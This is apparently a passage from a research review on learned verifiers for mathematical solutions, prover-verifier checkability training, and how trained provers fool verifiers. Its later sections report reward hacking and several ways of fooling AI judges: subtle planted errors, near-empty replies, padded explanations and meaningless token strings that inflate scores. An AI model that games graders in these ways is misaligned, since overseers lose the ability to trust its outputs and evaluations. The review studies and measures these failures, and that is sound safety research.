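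Other researchers have kept the sneaky role but replaced the scoring verifier. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) train a model to write subtly wrong solutions in one role and to report what is wrong with them in the other. A separate, frozen model uses each report to try to correct the solution, and the sneaky role gets a higher reward when the diagnosis or the correction fails.

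Under Zou and colleagues' formulas, a well-formatted wrong answer gets a reward of about 0.61 if the diagnosis succeeds and about 0.99 if it fails, while a correct answer gets at most 0.05. The reward depends first on the answer being wrong, as in the correctness-gated reward that trained badly for OpenAI, but this setup has no helpful prover whose style could make the sneaky one easy to identify. Zou and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model using a method based on OpenAI's and found its errors easier to correct. However, the diagnosing model sees the correct answer, so it learns to explain known errors rather than judge answers to unsolved problems.

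In *SPC* (2025), the sneaky model changes a single step of a correct solution, and a critic judges steps instead of whole solutions. Labelling a step is harder than labelling a final answer, so the researchers have a model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This needs no human labels, but it discards any wrong step that the model sometimes corrects.

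*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) replaces the verifier with several "listener" models. It has no sneaky role, so the training doesn't prepare listeners for solutions designed to mislead them. Its results support OpenAI's original motivation. Training only for correctness lowered a legibility score by 2.1 points on average, while training only for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5. The listener method scored close to the faithfulness-only version. Another language model assigned these scores.

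## Training verifiers to score solutions from stronger models

The verifier in checkability training begins as an ordinary learned verifier. OpenAI researchers had built such verifiers three years earlier for a different purpose, picking the best of many answers written by a language model.

### Labels from final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, worked with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that Kirchner and colleagues later used too. They trained their verifier in three steps:

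1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems and their written solutions.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train a second model on these labels to predict whether a solution is correct.

They stopped the first step after two passes through the data. With more training, the generator's solutions became too alike, and the verifier needs varied ones to learn from.

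To answer a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. With only a little training data, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorised the correct answers to the training problems before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

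A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on rough cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. In one of their examples, Jeff and Brad split $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff should get $80. The solution that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked highest gave Brad all $100 and Jeff $400.

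### Choosing the best of many solutions

Best-of-$n$ selection means picking the highest-scored of $n$ solutions. If a generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, at least one of $n$ independent tries is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 20%, this probability is 59% with four tries and 99% with twenty. With twenty or more tries, the result depends almost entirely on whether the verifier gives a correct solution the highest score.

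More tries also produce more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Suppose that one solution in 500 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. A sample of 100 would have an 18% chance of containing such a solution, and a sample of 400 would have a 55% chance. Cobbe and colleagues found that results with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. Choosing the most common answer among several top-ranked solutions helped. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

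### Scoring each step

Labels based on the final answer sometimes count flawed reasoning as correct, because two mistakes can cancel out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared verifiers trained on final-answer labels with verifiers trained on a label for every step. They paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset than GSM8K.

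The step verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 0.82. If one of them falls to 10%, the score falls to 0.08, and the reader can see which step caused the drop.

Labels are more useful on solutions that the verifier misjudges, so Lightman and colleagues mostly had people label solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current verifier. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. Checkability training also uses incorrect solutions that the previous verifier scored highly, but it trains a sneaky prover to write them, whereas Lightman and colleagues never trained their generator against the verifier.

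The step verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Its lead over the final-answer verifier grew with the number of solutions. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, with 100 solutions per question, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the final-answer verifier 63.8%, and a simple majority vote 61.3%. But on the calculus questions the final-answer verifier scored 68.9% and the vote 80.0%, so using a verifier can be worse than using none on problems unlike those it was trained on.

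The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. Step labels still gave better results. Labels for whole solutions also worked better when they came from the large step verifier than from checking the final answer, because the step verifier could detect solutions that reached the right answer by luck. However, an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final performance between step labels and outcome labels on grade-school problems.

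Human step labels are expensive, so researchers often estimate step labels by completing a solution many times from each step, or get them from a stronger model, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The second method doesn't work when the generator is already the strongest model available.

### Verifiers that reason before judging

Early verifiers read a solution and returned a score. A reasoning verifier, often called a generative verifier, writes out its check in words before giving a verdict. This uses the model's ability to reason and lets a person read why it rejected a solution.

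*RL Tango* (2025) describes a method for training a reasoning verifier and a generator together, using only final answers as labels. Both models have 7 billion parameters, but the generator starts from a version specialised in mathematics, so the verifier is initially weaker. The verifier judges each step as correct or incorrect, then judges the whole solution. Its reward depends on the final verdict, with a smaller part for following the format, and includes no feedback on whether its step judgements were right.

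The generator earns a reward for a correct answer and smaller rewards for the steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step earns $1/K$ if the verifier approves it and $-1/K$ if not. With the standard reinforcement-learning method GRPO, the step rewards start with a weight of 0.1, which shrinks to 0.001 during training to give the generator less reason to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns about models that optimise directly for learned step scores.

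Early in training the generator gets most problems wrong, so a verifier that labels every solution incorrect is usually right. The verifier did this until the researchers gave more weight to the rarer correct solutions.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, the generator averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained only on final answers. On the 2025 AIME, an American contest, it solved six of the 30 problems, while the other model solved three. The verifier also improved, scoring 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a solution. An instruction-tuned model of the same family and size scored 32.6. The verifier beat a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. But it scored well below Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which averaged 52.7, and another 7-billion-parameter verifier did much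 better on grade-school problems.

A smaller experiment shows why both models need to learn. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so the correct result of every step was known. When the researchers froze the generator, the verifier soon stopped improving. When they froze the verifier, its inaccurate judgements of steps held the generator back, and the generator ended up performing worse than one trained without a verifier.

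### Proofs and invented errors

Many mathematical tasks ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Experts at DeepSeek first scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then predicts the expert's score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores.

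Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof a score of 0 is rewarded in full even if the errors it lists don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether each reported error is real and justifies the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier gave those quality marks, so they are weaker evidence than expert marks would be.

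The generator trains next, against the finished verifier. It writes a proof and then grades its own work. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gave itself and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The table shows the highest reward for each combination, with $m=1$.

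| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't prove a statement therefore does better if it admits this. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

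As the generator improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, and a verifier that misses them can no longer train it. Shao and colleagues therefore run the verifier many times on each new proof, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof is labelled with their score. If it confirms no problems, the label is 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, a proof with a flaw that the verifier never notices would still be labelled 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept the flaw.

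For the hardest contest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, then rewrites the best proofs until one passes all 64 checks or it reaches 16 rounds. Experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

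Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a solution is correct only if each check has some chance of finding a flaw. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 will miss it about once in 850 cases.

### How far the generator outranks the verifier

Few of these verifiers were weaker than the model they judged.

| Work | What the verifier scores | Source of labels | Gap between the models |
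|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Whole solutions | Final answers | Usually none; a large generator with a small verifier also worked |
| Lightman and colleagues | Each step | People | None; both came from GPT-4 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Whole solutions | Final answers | Prover's initial training used about 1,000 times the computation |
| *RL Tango* | Each step and the whole solution | Final answers | Same size; verifier starts out weaker at mathematics |
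| Shao and colleagues | Whole proofs, with a list of errors | Experts, later the models themselves | None; one model ends up doing both jobs |

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the strongest system in the table, but it makes up for the missing gap by checking a proof 64 times, which takes far more computation than writing it once. This helps a company that wants better proofs, but a person or small model judging a stronger one can't simply trust the stronger model's checks. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a weak verifier could do the same job.

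### Automatic grades and expert grades

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces ProofAutoGrader, an automatic proof grader that ranked models similarly to human experts. Across 14 public models and 840 solutions, the correlation between its average grades and the experts' was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. On a pool of 170 internal models, it was 0.87. Because these correlations compare averages, they can hide errors on individual proofs. A grader that gives one point too many on half of a model's proofs and one point too few on the other half still gets the model's average right. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks when individual grades matter.

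The results are worse for individual proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them.

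Most of the models in the closest comparison also graded too generously, which weakens soundness. On the 0–7 scale, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, though DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.69 too few. Taking the most common of 16 grades barely changed this, leaving Gemini 1.38 points too high.

Grading improved more when Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each argument was, spending more attempts on the promising grades. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its excess fell to 0.34 points. Fine-tuning on synthetic flawed proofs raised agreement from 0.02 to 0.35 for one smaller model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for another when both had the reference solution and marking scheme. Without these, agreement was still below 0.1 for both after fine-tuning.

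The test is small, and its errors came from people following a marking scheme, not from models' own mistakes. *RefGrader* (2025) reports more favourable results on 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and solutions from another collection. Models reliably flagged incorrect proofs, including subtly incorrect ones, and mostly went wrong in deciding how much partial credit a proof deserved. This is the less serious fault for a verifier that only has to accept or reject. Experts don't find marking simple either. The benchmark in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) uses model-written marking schemes, and its five experts judged only about 85% of them reasonable.

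### When judging is easier than solving

According to Kirchner and colleagues, many proposals for supervising stronger AI share the hypothesis that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Factoring supports it, since checking factors is easier than finding them, and so do the small verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that people tend to judge other people's arguments better than their own. DeepSeek's generator also judged its own work poorly before it was trained in self-assessment.

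Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested the idea across 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each of 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solved the problems and also judged the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers. Three patterns came out:

- **Harder problems lead to more false rejections.** Verifiers recognised correct solutions less often as problems got harder. Their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty.
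- **Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.** As generators improved, verifiers rejected far fewer of their wrong solutions.
- **Better solvers are usually better judges.** On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a threshold.

The second pattern makes stronger models harder to check, because soundness falls as the gap between solver and verifier widens. But it can also help smaller models. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 shrank by about three quarters, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to filter out.

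None of these models had been trained as verifiers, and none of the generators had been trained to write checkable solutions, so Zhou and colleagues' results are a baseline for checkability training and don't show what it can achieve. Their third pattern still suggests a limit, because a model that judges a solution by solving the problem again can't judge solutions to problems it can't solve.

Some kinds of judging avoid this problem. A reader told that a certain line divides by zero only has to check that line, whereas a reader approving a proof has to check every line. Shao and colleagues found that reviewing a reported error was easier than finding one, and that models learned to do it from fewer examples. This favours having one model look for flaws and a weaker judge confirm them, though that doesn't protect the judge from flaws the first model fails to report.

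Reference solutions and marking schemes also make judging easier, and new research has neither. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October 2026, announced three results by the company's models in mathematics, computer science and physics. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

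## How provers fool learned verifiers

The models that graded olympiad proofs too generously did limited harm because nobody was training a prover on their grades. When a verifier's score is used as a reward, training reinforces each incorrect answer the verifier accepts.

Suppose a prover solves 60% of its problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. An ordinary solution passes 56% of the time. Suppose also that one solution in a thousand is of an odd kind that is always wrong and always passes. This kind is too rare to show up much in a test of the verifier. But reinforcement learning makes outputs with above-average reward more common, even if the prover has no intention to deceive, and this kind earns a reward of 1 when the average is 0.56. Once it makes up half of the prover's output, the verifier accepts 78% of solutions, but only 30% are right. When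 it makes up nine tenths, the verifier accepts 96% and 6% are right.

### When training finds the errors

A prover learns to exploit a verifier's error only if it comes across the error and gets more reward from exploiting it than from solving the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, describes three artificial errors. When a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word, the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it wrongly accepted answers with a certain opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit the third error, which worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

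Outcomes also depend on chance. In one set of ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A run that goes well is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has no serious flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that knowing a judge's flaws isn't enough to predict which ones a model will exploit.

Researchers usually can't see correctness fall during training, because the verifier stands in for an exact score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, a task where a program can work out exactly which facts the decision depends on. One of their flawed verifiers checked that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, but not that they were all relevant.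 The score from this verifier reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the exact score fell every time, but by widely varying amounts. Most of their verifiers were programs with a deliberate defect, and the one language-model judge they tried did no harm.

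*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the pattern with language models as verifiers. On a separate medical benchmark, a model trained against a weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while one trained against a stronger verifier was still improving at the end of the run.

### Three attacks on the 2024 verifiers

In OpenAI's main run, the sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier each round, but sharing weights with the helpful prover may have slowed it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore attacked the verifiers from five rounds with new provers that had only the sneaky role. They used the three rewards that they had already compared in training:

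- **Signed relative convincingness**, the reward from the main run, to test the effect of sharing weights.
- **Correctness-gated convincingness**, to test the verifier against a prover with different incentives.
- **Convincingness alone**, to test the verifier against a prover that only pursues a high score.

The first two attacks counted as successful when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and these wrong answers scored, on average, as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

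The attacks took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier was one hundredth of the prover's size, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against any verifier after round 0. When it was one thousandth of the prover's size, the first and third attacks kept working until round 4. The main run used this smaller size, so for most of that run the helpful prover learned from a verifier that an attack could still fool.

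The verifiers from the runs that rewarded convincingness alone generally became harder to fool with that reward, but only sometimes harder to fool with the other two.

Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete". The attacking provers saw only the verifier's score, whereas an attacker with access to the verifier's weights could search for its errors directly. The researchers suggest that the results reflect how much computation someone would need to train a prover that fools the verifier. On that reading, the results don't rule out a successful attack.

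### From many mistakes to one

As in the problem about Shawna's father, the sneaky prover's errors grew subtler over the rounds. In one problem from round 0, John takes three exams in a total of three hours. He spends 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second, so the third takes 45 minutes. The sneaky solution gets every calculation wrong. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

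In a problem from round 3, Tom and Jerry paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution adds up the area correctly, then gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25. It rounds this up to four gallons, which cost $200, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. Everything after the division follows from it, so a reader who doesn't check the division will find nothing wrong.

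Kirchner and colleagues measured this change by asking GPT-4 to rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. Each solution's flaws were now confined to one place, where GPT-4 could still find them. The flaws also became harder for people under time pressure to spot, according to a pilot study whose design had problems.

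The trend has exceptions. The verifier gave another sneaky solution from round 3 a high score even though it included the claim that November has 11 days.

### Blind spots in newer verifiers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge accepted. They then tested a range of judges on ten empty replies, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening, across five sets of questions. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the reply, so the empty replies should have been easy to reject.

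| Judge | Average share of empty replies accepted | Highest share for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded replies | 1.1% | 11.5% |
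| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on those and 20,000 near-empty replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, so a larger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. Having the judge reason first and vote five times helped the larger model somewhat, but raised the smaller one's average from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped a lot in mathematics. On grade-school problems, the larger model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the judge then had little to do except compare the reply with the reference answer. This fix doesn't work without a reference answer.

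Step-level verifiers have different weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open verifiers from the Skywork and Qwen families. Rewording a solution barely changed the scores, as it should. But the Qwen verifier often still gave a solution a high score when it was attached to an unrelated question. Skywork penalised this mismatch but was less reliable at catching false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

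Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on contest problems with only the verifier's score as the reward. The score rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right, and they attribute 43% of the rise to style. The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. Training with Skywork's verifier pushed the model towards elaborate but flawed solutions, while Qwen's pushed it towards very short text that avoided errors by containing almost nothing.

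The way a verifier combines its step scores can also be exploited. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9 and a wrong one that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.74. Adding five harmless steps that score 0.95 raises the average to about 0.85 without fixing the wrong step. Using the lowest score instead keeps the overall score at 0.1. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. On the Qwen verifier, they found 44 such edits when step scores were averaged and one when the lowest score was used. Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest score for Qwen, but their model exploited it, since a solution with almost no content may have no low-scoring step.

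### Whether repairs carry over

The obvious repair is to retrain the verifier on the answers that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled it as incorrect, and added it to the training data. The verifier's error rate on ten test replies fell from 12.6% to 1.1% with ordinary graded replies alone, which accounted for most of the improvement, and to 0.1% with the added examples. None of the test replies appeared in the training data, so the repair worked on new wording. Agreement with human judges was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without the added examples. But the test replies were the same kind of text as those examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the verifier got better at rejecting full-length wrong solutions.

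Shihab and Afrin retrained a step-level verifier on the edits they had found and then searched again from scratch. The rate of successful exploits fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest increase in score from a single edit fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The retrained verifier was no worse at picking the best of four solutions. But the new search used the same kinds of edit, so the results are evidence only about new attacks of a known type.

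Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a verifier against a generator that learns to fool it, as in a prover–verifier game. The generator alters a correct step in a solution and earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the verifier's training data consists of correct steps, and the other half comes from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier versions are included so that the verifier doesn't forget how to catch older errors. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

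The generator's errors became subtler here too. On a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces, then misread the rules, and finally took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one. The trained verifier still missed some errors. It accepted a solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series that didn't alternate, and another that used an inequality where its conditions didn't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too small to make errors of this kind, in which case the verifier had little chance to learn to catch them.

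The main evidence of benefit is that models guided by the verifier were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than with the best competing verifier. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with the verifier as its reward also scored 86.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 80.0% when trained on final answers, so optimising against the verifier did not make accuracy collapse in that run. These results measure the verifier's usefulness, but they don't show how often it accepted deceptive steps before and after training.

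In the experiments behind *Gaia2* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with complicated code that confused the judge. Adding a style check stopped this. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a method that learns from rejections and avoids directly rewarding acceptances, because rejections are more trustworthy when a verifier checks only some of the ways an answer can be wrong.

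### Why surviving an attack doesn't prove soundness

Soundness must hold against every prover, but an attack tests only some. If a verifier rejects all 1,000 wrong answers in a random sample from some source, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 0.3% of wrong answers from that source. A training run that samples 100,000 wrong answers could still include about 300 that pass, and reinforcement learning would make answers like those more common. The 0.3% bound would then no longer apply, because the prover's answers would differ from those in the original source.

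The same problem affects tests where researchers tell a model to deceive, such as the two stress tests by Zhang and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended, and 9.1% when Sonnet also had instructions to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Zhang and colleagues say these rates cover two strategies and aren't an upper limit on what other provers could achieve.

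A verifier that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of meaningless text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. With 100 tokens, they raised the score from the smallest Skywork verifier from 0.24 to 0.95. The score from the Qwen verifier instead fell from 0.66 to 0.44, yet it was one of the verifiers that reinforcement learning went on to exploit.

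Trying many kinds of attack helps, but Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of attack types repaired doesn't limit how severe the worst remaining one can be. They illustrate this with an artificial set of 576 attack types of known severity. After they repaired 96% of them, the worst one left was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start.

They also prove a worst-case guarantee under stronger conditions, which require knowing how far any possible attack can be from one already tested and how quickly the verifier's errors can grow over that distance. Nobody has these figures for solutions written in ordinary language, and Shihab and Afrin say that their grid of 25 kinds of edit doesn't come close to covering them.

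## Measuring whether outputs are checkable

Surviving an attack doesn't prove that a learned verifier is sound, so researchers have to combine several measurements, each of which can look good even when the outputs aren't checkable. It makes sense to test the verifier alone before using trained attackers and human readers, because researchers can use the results of tests that take fewer resources to interpret the results of those that take more.

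### The verifier without the prover

The baseline is how often the verifier reaches the right answer when it sees only the question. The value of the prover's help is the increase in the verifier's accuracy over that baseline.

A low baseline can make the prover look more useful than it is, as with the over-strict lone verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment. If the baseline is high, the verifier may be solving each problem itself instead of checking the solution.

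High accuracy with the prover's help doesn't show that outputs are checkable either, because the verifier may only have learned to recognize a telltale pattern in the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues also wanted a protocol that would still work with provers more capable than the one used in training, which accuracy during training can't show.

### Two acceptance rates

The next measurement is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the prover is right. If a helpful prover solves 70% of problems and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers, only 63% of problems end with a correct answer that the verifier accepts.

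The share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts matters as much as the share of correct answers it accepts. Subtracting the share for incorrect answers from the share for correct ones gives Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts everything or decides by coin toss.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's correct first answers and 36.9% of its wrong ones, so J was 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 25.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers and 32.1% of its wrong ones, so J was slightly negative. These provers were defending their honest best answers, so the figures don't measure soundness.

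Even for honest provers, a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two other models. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the scores of both, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In checkability training the prover changes every round, so a rate measured on an early prover may not apply to a later one.

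### What an accepted answer is worth

How far to trust an accepted answer depends on how often the prover is right. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, and the prover is right 60% of the time, about 96% of accepted answers are right. If the prover is right only 5% of the time, 2,000 answers include 100 correct ones and 1,900 incorrect ones. The verifier accepts 90 of the correct answers and 95 of the incorrect ones, so only 49% of accepted answers are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same effect in practice when accepted answers were rechecked, with more false acceptances on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

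The raw acceptance rate is also a poor estimate of the prover's accuracy. In the second case the verifier accepts 185 of 2,000 answers, or 9.25%, but only 5% are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which can be written as

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

where $p$ is the raw acceptance rate, $t$ and $f$ are the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers, and $\theta$ is the estimated accuracy. Here it gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is 5%. The denominator is Youden's J. If J is only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in $p$ moves the estimate by ten points.

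Repeated attempts make false acceptances more likely. If a prover submits twenty wrong answers and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, though. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. So 64% can be too low for a prover that has found such an answer and too high for one that hasn't.

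Iyengar also gives an exact formula for a system that samples $N$ answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If $a$ is the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that it is accepted, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

For the usually wrong prover, $a$ is 0.045 and $s$ is 0.0925. With 100 samples, at least one is correct 99.4% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 49% of the time. More samples can't raise that figure above $a/s$, which is also about 49%.

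Asking more judges doesn't always make accepted answers more reliable. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time, is fooled 80% of the time by 6% of wrong answers, and always rejects the other wrong answers. A single verdict then lets through 4.8% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many verdicts lets through nearly all the correct answers, 1.11 times as many as before, but also the full 6% of wrong ones, 1.25 times as many, so a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. Iyengar found that real judges had this problem on the competition maths problems but not on the science questions of GPQA.

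### Steps until a new attacker succeeds

Acceptance rates cover one set of wrong answers. Researchers measure how hard it is to find more damaging ones by counting the training steps a new attacker needs to fool the frozen verifier.

The number of steps an attacker needs depends on how success is defined. In two of the three attacks that Kirchner and colleagues ran, the attacker's wrong answers had to score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct answers from the same round. If the helpful prover's scores rise between rounds, the attacker needs more steps even if the verifier scores wrong answers exactly as before. Because the criterion is an average, an attack can also count as a failure even though a sizeable minority of its wrong answers pass.

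Runs also have to end at some point. Kirchner and colleagues stopped at 8,000 steps, so their results can't distinguish a verifier that would have failed at step 8,001 from one that would never have failed. The number of steps before a verifier fails also depends on the attacker's starting skill and training settings. This number is more useful for ranking verifiers under the same attacks, as Kirchner and colleagues did, than for measuring absolute security.

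### Balanced best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-$n$ accuracy improves whenever the prover improves. A verifier that picks at random is right 30% of the time with a prover that is right 30% of the time, and 80% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time. To remove this effect, Kirchner and colleagues used a balanced version:

1. Sample up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem from the helpful prover at the end of a round.
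2. Choose a number $n$ and keep the problems with at least $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ incorrect solutions.
3. Combine $n/2$ of each, let that round's verifier pick the solution it scores highest, and record how often the pick is correct.

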